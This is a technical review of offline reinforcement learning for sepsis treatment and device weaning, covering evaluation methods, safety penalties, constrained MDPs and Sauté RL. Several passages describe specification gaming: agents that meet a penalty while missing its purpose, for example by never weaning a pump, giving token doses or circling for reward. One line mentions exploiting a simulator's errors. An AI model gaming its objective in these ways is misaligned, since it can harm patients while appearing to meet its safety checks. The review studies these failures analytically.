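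Jia and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, which they took as a sign that the policy was valid. But the original policy produced the same pattern, so the plot doesn't distinguish a policy with jumps in 35% of patients from one with jumps in 8%. Severity of illness could also explain the pattern, because a doctor who gives far more than the policy recommends is often treating a very sick patient. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a similar comparison but treats the result only as an association.

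That work also warns against comparing values calculated under different rewards. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by putting their penalty in the training loss, so the reward was the same for both learned policies.

### How far to trust off-policy evaluation

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, explain the main alternatives to a fitted patient model. Importance sampling gives each patient's record a weight, which is the product over all steps of how much more or less likely the new policy $\pi_e$ was than the doctors' policy $\pi_b$ to choose the recorded dose:

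$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The method is correct on average, but its results vary enormously when records are long. Over 18 steps, a patient's weight is almost 1,500 if the ratio is 1.5 at each step and about 0.000004 if it is 0.5, so a few patients can determine the whole estimate.

Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a network to predict the policy's future rewards. Its results are more stable, but it has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors rarely gave. Doubly robust methods start from such predictions and use the weights to correct them.

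The effective sample size shows how many patients the weights really use:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when their weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%. In Jia and colleagues' test set, 0.21% would be between four and five patients. Their model-based method doesn't use these weights, but it also has little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely chose.

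Different methods can also give very different values for the same policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reports these results for its selected policy:

| Method | Learned policy | Doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The learned policy does better than the doctors under all three methods, but the choice of method changes the policy's value by up to 9.24, which is 14 times the largest difference between the policy and the doctors. Comparing values from different methods could therefore reverse the result. Jia and colleagues' comparison of a modelled value with an observed one carries some of this risk.

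Agreement between methods is reassuring only if their errors are independent. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new policy on 500 patients from MIMIC-III. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate was 0.214 higher for the new policy than for the doctors, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation agreed, and Pei and colleagues consider this agreement more informative than either estimate alone because the methods fail in different ways. However, the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted Q-values, so an error in those could bias both estimates. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from training the fitted models.

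More precise estimates wouldn't remove confounding. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, points out that these models assume the data include everything doctors acted on, which is rarely true. A doctor's overall impression of a patient, for example, may never enter the record. The review recommends treating most results as hypotheses to test.

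Four-hour windows can also inflate the estimates. They did so in diabetes simulations by Frost and colleagues, where fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on data with the original timings. Few researchers would discover such an error in practice. Of the 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied only on past records, two used simulators and three tested their models in human trials.

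A paper on "toxic mimicry" in the November 2026 conference programme of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) goes further, arguing that fitted Q-evaluation assesses only how well a policy imitates doctors. That seems too strong, since the method does predict outcomes, but its predictions are most reliable where the policy and the doctors agree.

### What the sepsis benchmarks can test

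*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, found that evaluation methods were largely inconsistent and called for a standard framework. A shared simulator is one way to make results comparable. In ICU-Sepsis, a simulator by Choudhary and colleagues, researchers can calculate any policy's survival rate exactly. But the doctors' estimated policy and a policy that picks treatments at random both have a survival rate of 78% in the simulator.

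The reason is how ICU-Sepsis handles rare treatments. If a treatment occurs too seldom in a given state, the simulator gives it the average effect of the common treatments in that state. A random policy therefore mostly receives the results of reasonable care. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated that only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment have enough data. They compared the average rule with an alternative that assumes every rare treatment kills the patient:

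| Policy | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival under the average rule | Highest survival the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Together, the columns show how little the data establish, although the alternative rule is deliberately extreme and a rare treatment is not necessarily dangerous. One policy is certain to beat another only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Among comparisons in which at least one policy used rare treatments, Alif and colleagues could settle only 6.6% in this way. The figure rose to 46.3% when they assumed that rare treatments are no better than the common ones they replace. Half of the conclusions that needed this assumption no longer held if rare treatments had as little as 9% of the largest possible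 hidden benefit.

The researchers also tested the approach on a simulator whose true behaviour they knew. When they estimated the effects of common treatments from data, 10.6% of the comparisons treated as settled were wrong. In a version that hid whether patients had diabetes, 43.7% were wrong. Missing information about patients can therefore make a ranking unreliable even when researchers handle rare treatments carefully.

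These findings apply to the dose-change experiment because large jumps in dose are rare in the records. Jia and colleagues' patient model still had to predict the outcomes of these jumps, and the original policy used them far more than the modified one. The estimated loss of 2.83 points between the two policies may therefore depend partly on those predictions. ICU-Sepsis couldn't resolve this question, and Choudhary and colleagues advise against using it to draw medical conclusions.

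*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, addresses some of these problems. It uses MIMIC-III records to build simulated patients whose condition changes continuously. The policy's own doses affect what happens to these patients next, which fixed records can't show. The benchmark reports effectiveness and safety separately, measuring effectiveness by SOFA scores and safety by the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L.

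The average SOFA score can improve while the share of safe time falls. When policies trained for individual patients could choose when to adjust treatment, the score improved from 6.41 to 6.20, but safe time fell from 97.5% to 96.0%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once.

The researchers also trained a deep Q-network on fixed data and tested it on ten simulated patients. The version trained on the whole population had an average SOFA score of 9.20, worse than the 5.89 for the policies that had generated its data. The comparison was demanding because those policies had trained directly on each simulated patient. Still, the result shows that offline Q-learning doesn't always improve on the behaviour it learns from.

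MedGym's safety measure doesn't include sudden dose changes, but researchers could add a count of them. Because MedGym's doses are continuous, the count wouldn't be affected by the wide gap between dose levels 3 and 4. Researchers could then measure how often a policy changes doses suddenly when simulated patients actually receive them. Estimating the harm from these changes would be harder, because the simulated patients' responses were learned from records in which doctors seldom made them.

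## Putting the safety penalty in the reward

Unlike the penalty that Jia and colleagues added to the training loss, a penalty in the reward also changes the value of the decisions that lead up to a jump in dose. The size of the penalty is hard to choose because an agent will accept a small one whenever the expected benefit is larger, and a very large one can stop it from making a sudden change that the patient needs.

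### How the penalty reaches earlier decisions

The designer subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the dose jumps:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$$

As before, $c_t$ is 1 for a jump and 0 otherwise, and the state must include the previous dose.

Suppose a patient has received no vasopressor and reaches window 4 with falling blood pressure. Going straight to the top dose is worth 10, and a gradual increase is worth 8. A penalty changes the choice only if it is above 2. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 2.5, with a discount factor of 0.99 and no other rewards along the way. All values are invented.

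| Decision | Value without penalty | Value with a penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Window 4: jump to the top dose | 10 | 7.5 |
| Window 4: increase gradually | 8 | 8 |
| Window 3: give no drug | 9.9 | 7.92 |
| Window 3: start level 2 early | 9 | 9 |

In window 4, the best available value falls from 10 to 8. The value of giving no drug in window 3 depends on that best value, so it falls from 9.9 to 7.92. Starting level 2 in window 3 is now the better choice, so the agent learns to prepare for the increase. A penalty of 2.5 lowers the value of giving no drug in window 3 by only 1.98, because the agent can avoid the penalty by switching to the gradual increase.

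In offline learning, the penalty appears only in recorded steps where a doctor made a jump. The network has to estimate the value of other jumps from similar cases. Designers can avoid part of this problem because they know the immediate penalty for every action in advance. They can train the network to estimate a quantity $G$ that leaves out the immediate penalty, then subtract the penalty before choosing the best action:

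$$G_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[G(s',a') - \lambda c(s',a')\right]$$

The policy then picks the action with the highest $G(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$. Every jump carries the full penalty, even one that no doctor ever made, but the estimate of what happens to the patient afterwards still depends on the data.

### What a far larger penalty does

For the patient above, a penalty of 30 leads to the same choices as a penalty of 2.5, but the choices differ for patients who need the jump. Suppose another patient is declining fast, so a jump is worth 6 and a gradual increase −4. On Raghu and colleagues' scale of +15 for survival and −15 for death, these values correspond to survival rates of roughly 70% and 37%.

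One window earlier, this patient was stable and had a 10% chance of such a decline. If the patient stays stable, giving no drug leads to a value of 12, and giving a low dose leads to 11.5 because the drug was unnecessary. After a decline, a patient already on level 2 can go to the top dose without a penalty. The table leaves out discounting.

| Penalty | After the decline: jump | After the decline: gradual increase | One window earlier: no drug | One window earlier: low dose |
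|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 11.4 | 10.95 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | −4 | 11.15 | 10.95 |
| 30 | −24 | −4 | 10.4 | 10.95 |

With a penalty of 30, the agent doesn't make the jump that would have given the declining patient the better chance. It also gives every stable patient a low dose as a precaution, although nine out of ten don't need it. The agent starts giving this precautionary dose once the penalty exceeds 4.5, and it starts avoiding necessary jumps at 10.

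In these examples, a penalty between 2 and 4.5 prevents the first patient's unnecessary jump without changing any decision for the second patient. Real patients differ much more, so a single penalty that suits everyone may not exist. Designers also have only uncertain estimates of the values.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot enforce a requirement

Extra rewards can change a policy in ways the designer did not intend. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

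$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole record, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero after the last step, the discounted total from state $s$ is always $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does. Every action's Q-value therefore shifts by the same amount:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping does not change the ranking of the actions or the best policy. It can help an agent learn faster, but it cannot stop the best policy from breaking a safety requirement.

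Suppose a designer gives a potential of −30 to any state that immediately follows a jump and 0 to all others. When the agent jumps, it loses 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 points. If it does not jump again in the next window, it gains 30 points, which are worth 29.7 after discounting. The two amounts cancel, so the jump is still worth 10 and the gradual increase is still worth 8.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some decision problem. If the best policy breaks a requirement, a designer who wants to enforce that requirement has to use an extra reward without this form and accept that the best policy will change. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) notes that penalties can leave the best policy unchanged, except in robot navigation, where a safe robot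 has to go around obstacles.

### The retrained AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues added a safety penalty to the reward of the AI Clinician. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski explain that Jia had identified the original agent's lack of hard rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. They compare such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

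Clinical experts defined four scenarios to cover underdosing and overdosing of both drugs. The table shows how often each situation arose in the MIMIC-III data and how often clinicians made the unsafe choice. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) and central venous pressure (CVP) are in mmHg. CVP is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Unsafe choices by clinicians |
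|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL/hour of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

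Even before retraining, the AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in C was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward at every recorded decision that met one of the four definitions, and retrained the agent with Q-learning. They found the figure by trial and error and described it as "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". Survival adds 100 points and death subtracts 100, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to lowering the chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, ignoring discounting.

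| Policy | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share | Median estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

The retrained agent made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians, but only 5.7% fewer than the original agent. Some of the improvement over the original agent could come from the change of algorithm, because Komorowski and colleagues had solved for the original policy directly, without Q-learning. The clinicians' total is also slightly uncertain, because the four scenario counts add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the total reported. Decisions that belong to two scenarios could explain the difference, but because it is such a round number, it may also be a mistake.

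Festor and colleagues concluded that they had improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The values of 99.5 and 90 don't show whether this is true because, as they point out, the second includes the penalties. A rough calculation suggests that the penalties could explain the whole difference. If 1.92% of decisions incur a 30-point penalty over 18 steps, the discounted total is about 9.5 points per patient. Estimated survival may therefore not have changed. Calculating both policies' values from survival alone would show whether it did.

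The absolute values are not very credible. A value of 99.5 means that almost every patient survives, and a value of 0 means that only half do. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark was also built from MIMIC-III records, and about 77% of the patients in those records survived.

### Why so many unsafe decisions remained

The AI Clinician groups patients into 750 coarse states and makes the same recommendation for every patient in a state. Patients with pressures of 52 and 60 can share a state, although only the first meets the definition for scenario A. If the agent recommends no treatment for that state, its decision for the first patient counts as unsafe.

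Coarse states can't be the whole explanation, however. Nine of the 25 actions, those that combine vasopressor levels 1 to 3 with fluid levels 1 to 3, aren't unsafe under any of the four definitions, whatever the patient's readings. If the records contained enough examples of these actions in every state, a sufficiently large penalty would bring the count to zero.

The finite penalty is therefore part of the cause, and coarse states make it weaker. Q-learning averages the penalty over all patients in a state who received the same action. If a share $q$ of them met an unsafe definition, the average penalty is only $30q$:

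| Share of these decisions that were unsafe | Average penalty | Survival benefit that outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 15 percentage points |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 percentage points |
| 10% | 3 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.75 percentage points |

Scenario A accounted for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, but such low pressure occurred at only 3% of all decision points. Many states probably mix a few of these patients with many others. In those states, a small estimated advantage from withholding treatment would outweigh the penalty.

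The records may also make withholding treatment look good. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with lower SOFA scores and lactate levels. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Such patients would tend to survive, which raises the estimated value of withholding treatment.

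Some decisions that met a definition were not mistakes, so a count of zero would be the wrong target. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure unusually high after a brain haemorrhage to counter narrowed arteries, and some patients with untreated low pressure were probably receiving end-of-life care despite efforts to exclude them.

Two experiments would separate the causes. Researchers could retrain the agent with penalties of 60 and 120 and see how far the number of unsafe decisions falls. They could also keep the penalty at 30 but split each state according to whether the patient meets the condition for each scenario. If the split removed most of the unsafe decisions, averaging within states was the main problem. The split would also allow a smaller penalty, because the penalty would no longer affect patients with safe readings.

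### Clinical testing since 2022

The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan by the team behind the AI Clinician to test it in stages at two British NHS trusts. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The system would first run in "shadow mode", producing recommendations that the doctors on duty would not see. A later stage would show the recommendations to clinicians to find out whether they considered the tool acceptable.

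A second study, XP2, was to run the system in real time in intensive care. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants, including senior doctors who would evaluate the system. The study was scheduled for February to June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. Neither study appears to have published results.

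In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the team (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) also studied how doctors respond to advice. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physician chose doses, saw a recommendation and could then change the doses. Two of the six recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

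Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Including requests for a senior opinion raised the figure to 92%, which left about six of 76 unsafe recommendations neither stopped nor referred. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The nurse's attempts to talk them into changing their dose succeeded only 5% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that a doctor's judgement can act as a barrier against extreme doses. The study didn't test the AI Clinician's own advice, because the researchers wrote all the recommendations. The errors were also deliberately extreme, and doctors may find moderate errors harder to spot. Half the doctors wore working eye-trackers, which showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to check them.

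*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied less obvious errors. In the records of 6,928 sepsis patients, an AI system's recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave the system's advice to 228 American physicians for six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

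In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive-care clinicians and nurses at three London hospitals about how the tool might fit into a hospital. According to Eureka Magazine's *How Smart Tech from Imperial College London Is Transforming Care*, researchers at Imperial are working with a hospital in California to train the AI Clinician for children's intensive care. None of these studies measures what happens to patients when doctors follow the retrained policy.

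### Penalties that increase near an unsafe state

The penalties described so far are all or nothing. An agent receives no warning as it approaches the limit, so it can learn to avoid unsafe decisions only after making them or finding them in the records. Marchesini and colleagues addressed this with a graded penalty for robots.

They wrote rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". Each rule covers a region of similar situations. When the robot enters that region, the training program samples situations from it and asks what the current policy would do in each:

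$$\text{violation} = \frac{\text{sampled situations in which the policy picks the forbidden action}}{\text{all sampled situations}}$$

The program subtracts this fraction from the reward. If the policy would drive forward in 40 of 100 sampled situations, the penalty is 0.4, even if the robot avoids the obstacle this time. With 100 samples, the estimate differed from an exact calculation by 0.69% on average and took about 0.05 seconds instead of more than two and a half minutes.

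Marchesini and colleagues then tested the robots in a simulated room that was not used in training. The robots could pass through the obstacles, but each collision added to their cost.

| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Fixed penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Graded penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Separate limit on collision cost | 2.5 | 18.2 |

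The graded penalty did better than the fixed one on both measures, but the robots still collided. The method doesn't guarantee safety, and someone has to know the task well enough to write the rules. When the robot had an accident that no rule covered, the program created a new rule for the area around the accident.

For drug dosing, the training program could take a patient who has had no vasopressor and slightly vary their blood pressure and laboratory results. If the policy recommended the top dose for 30 of 100 variations, the penalty would be 0.3 times its full size. This would penalize the policy before it recommended a jump in dose for the real patient, and would help with robustness, which R0 does not cover. The program would have to recalculate these penalties throughout training because they change with the policy.

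### Weaning patients off a heart pump

A system for patients whose hearts cannot pump enough blood also penalizes sudden changes. Doctors can insert a small pump to support the heart, then gradually reduce its power level as the patient recovers. The level runs from 2 to 9, and the manufacturer suggests reducing it by two levels at a time.

Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, used records from 379 patients to train a policy called CORMPO to choose the pump's level each hour. The state holds the past hour of 12 measurements, including the pump's speed. Each level has its own constant speed, so the state has enough information to recognise a sudden change of level.

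The reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{phys}} - \beta_1\,\text{ACP} + \beta_2\,\text{WS}$$

The physiological reward $r_{\text{phys}}$ depends on blood pressure, heart rate and the strength of the pulse. The weaning score WS favours lowering the level by one or two steps while the patient is stable and penalises raising it. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weights. The action-change penalty adds up all changes of more than two levels:

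$$\text{ACP} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} |a_i - a_{i-1}|\;\mathbb{1}\left(|a_i - a_{i-1}| > 2\right)$$

Going from level 8 to level 4 in one hour adds 4 to the penalty, while going to level 6 first adds nothing. The dose-change term of Jia and colleagues penalises only the excess over its limit, but this penalty counts the whole change once it passes the limit, so the smallest penalised change adds 3 before weighting.

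Tumay and colleagues tested the policies in a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how a patient will respond to each level. The table shows average results over simulated six-hour periods.

| Policy | Physiological reward | Action-change penalty | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Network trained to imitate doctors | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO, the general method that CORMPO extends | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
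| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

Each penalised change adds at least 3 to the score, so CORMPO's score of 0.018 means at most one such change in about 170 six-hour periods. The doctors' score means at most about six in every ten periods. CORMPO also had the highest physiological reward, so in this simulation fewer sudden changes did not mean less stability.

The action-change penalty may not explain the whole result, because CORMPO also penalizes combinations of state and action that are rare in the records, which would discourage unusual jumps too. The digital twin is another weakness. It learned from the same kind of records and, by the researchers' description, was also used in training, so a policy can score well by exploiting the twin's errors. The pump's manufacturer, Abiomed, helped fund the work.

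### Satisfying the penalty but missing its purpose

An agent can avoid every sudden change in pump level by never changing the level. Tumay and colleagues warned that an action-change score of zero is undesirable because the patient has to come off the pump eventually, so they included the weaning score.

This approach was only partly successful. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared CORMPO with newer methods on the same task. CORMPO had the lowest action-change penalty but a low weaning score. Another method kept patients the most stable by changing the level more often, but it also largely neglected weaning. Tumay and colleagues concluded that researchers need to look at all three measures together.

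The robots trained with a separate limit on collisions had a similar problem. Their collision cost was almost as low as with the graded penalty, but they reached a third as many goals. In a training room with moving obstacles, they did not learn to navigate effectively, and robots that make little progress have few chances to collide.

The retrained AI Clinician may be a subtler case. It recommended more low-dose vasopressors than the original, and Festor and colleagues suggest this may have been to treat neglected low blood pressure. But any vasopressor dose takes a decision outside scenario A, so for a patient with a pressure of 45, the lowest dose avoids the penalty even if it is far too small to help. The published counts don't show whether the extra low doses improved treatment or only avoided the penalty.

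Bonuses meant to guide an agent can fail in the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell discuss a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it gained reward for moving towards a goal but lost none for moving away. Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the agent lose as much reward for moving away as it gains for moving closer. But this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it doesn't work for a safety penalty that has to change that policy.

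Designers can base a safety penalty on the hazard's effect on the patient. In scenario A, the penalty could continue until the patient's pressure rises above 55, so a token dose would no longer avoid it. But the agent would also lose points when the right treatment failed, and might learn to favour excessive doses. A penalty for high pressure, as in scenario B, would need to balance that tendency.

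Developers can also test whether an agent serves its purpose without relying on the reward. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes audits that make controlled changes to a patient's readings and compare the agent's response with clinical guidelines. For the AI Clinician, an auditor could lower a recorded patient's blood pressure from 65 to 45 and check whether the recommended dose rises enough to matter. The audit should use changes that the reward does not cover, because an agent can learn to satisfy any test that is part of its training.

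## Separate safety limits, safety budgets and hard limits on actions

With a fixed penalty, designers have to decide how many reward points to subtract for a sudden dose change, and clinicians have no obvious way to judge that number. They can more easily say how many patients can be allowed to have a sudden change. In a constrained Markov decision process, designers set this kind of limit and the training algorithm finds the penalty weight.

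### From a penalty weight to a limit

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total constraint cost. The problem is then:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The limit $d$ can match a requirement directly. Suppose the constraint cost is 1 at a patient's first large dose change and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Then $J_c$ is the share of patients with at least one large change, and setting $d$ to 0.04 expresses the 4% ceiling in the measurable version of R0. The state must include the previous dose and a flag for whether the patient has already had a large change.

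Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single number, so most methods turn the limit back into a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its score as low as you like, which rules the policy out. If it stays within the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ or the cost exactly equals the limit, and the score is just the reward. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the agent maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$, which is the fixed penalty of the previous section. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the weight after each round of training:

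$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The table shows three rounds with $\eta = 10$ and a limit of 0.04. The first share, 35%, comes from the sepsis experiment, and the others are invented.

| Round | Multiplier | Patients with a large change | Excess over the limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
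| 2 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 3.6 |

The multiplier rises while too many patients have large changes and falls when the policy is stricter than it needs to be. Festor and colleagues had to find their 30-point penalty by trial and error, and this rule would have automated the search.

The rule depends on an accurate value of $J_c$. A robot can measure this value by acting, but an offline agent has to estimate it, because its own doses would change the patients' later conditions. If the estimate is too low, the multiplier stops rising too early.

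*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other ways to enforce a limit. One is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update using a local approximation of the constraint rather than a penalty weight.

### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on $J_c$ restricts only the average across patients. If clinicians allow an average of one large dose change per patient, a policy that makes ten large changes for each of ten patients and none for the other 90 meets the limit exactly.

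Such a policy can even be optimal. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, give an example with two actions. One action earns 1 point and lets the agent continue, and the other earns nothing and ends the episode. The agent should collect as much as possible, but its total should be at most 1. Ignoring discounting, the best policy that looks only at the current state continues with probability 1/2 at every step. Its average total is 1, but half of the episodes earn nothing and a quarter earn 2 or more. An agent that remembers its total can earn exactly 1 every time by continuing once and then stopping.

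The same thing happened in a simulated driving task with a limit of 25 on the safety cost. A policy trained with a limit on the average cost had a mean cost of 19.2, but it still exceeded 25 in 29% of runs, and the mean cost of those runs was 48.1.

Some requirements apply at every step, such as "never change the dose by more than 0.75 in one step". *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a state-wise constrained process, in which the cost of every transition must stay below a limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a limit in every state requires a separate multiplier for each state, because a single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in all of them. With continuous patient data there are infinitely many states, so a neural network has to supply the multipliers.

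### Sauté RL, step by step

A limit on each patient's total falls between a limit on the average over all patients and a limit on every step. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented" RL, enforces this kind of limit by augmenting the state.

The first step is to add the remaining safety budget, $z_t$, to the state. It starts at the limit, $z_0 = d$, and each constraint cost reduces it:

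$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

The discount factor for constraint costs, $\gamma_c$, makes later costs count for less. Dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma_c$ expresses it in the current step's units, so the same formula works at every step. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c$ to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the update to subtraction. The process remains Markov, as it did with the counters and timers described earlier.

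The second step is to change what the agent optimises once the budget runs out. Sootla and colleagues write the objective as a task cost to minimise. Written as a reward, it becomes:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

In theory $n$ is infinite, but in practice it is a large number. Constraint costs are never negative, so a patient's total can't fall back under the limit after exceeding it. Requiring $z_t \ge 0$ at every step is therefore the same as limiting the final total.

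The table follows an invented patient with a budget of two large dose changes.

| Window | Budget at the start | Large change in this window | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | Clinical reward |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Clinical reward |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Clinical reward |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | Clinical reward |
| 5 | −1 | No | $-n$ |

The third change exceeds the budget in window 4, and the penalty starts in window 5. In a short record, designers should check the budget after the action instead, or a change in the last window would incur no penalty.

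The third step is to run any ordinary algorithm on the new problem. Sootla and colleagues proved that the Bellman equation holds for every finite $n$, with an optimal policy that depends on both the state and the remaining budget. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. If that problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected task cost, the policy satisfies the limit *almost surely* (with probability one). A policy that exceeded the budget in even one episode out of a million would not qualify, because the infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite.

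The finite-cost condition is important in medicine. A policy can always stay within a budget for dose changes, because it chooses the doses. But it can't always stay within a budget for hours of low blood pressure, since some patients will deteriorate under any treatment. In that case, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and the theorem provides no guarantee.

### What the experiments with Sauté RL found

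Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested most of the resulting policies on 100 runs each. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, they applied Sauté to three standard algorithms, and no run exceeded the budget. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of these algorithms each exceeded it in some runs. Five hundred runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, so the experiment alone can't establish that Sauté stays within the budget "almost surely".

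A double-pendulum task showed the risk of limiting only the average cost. The Lagrangian method and CPO learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely. In a harder task with simulated robots and dozens of sensor readings, Sauté exceeded the budget in only a few runs but performed worse on average than the Lagrangian method and CPO, which exceeded it regularly.

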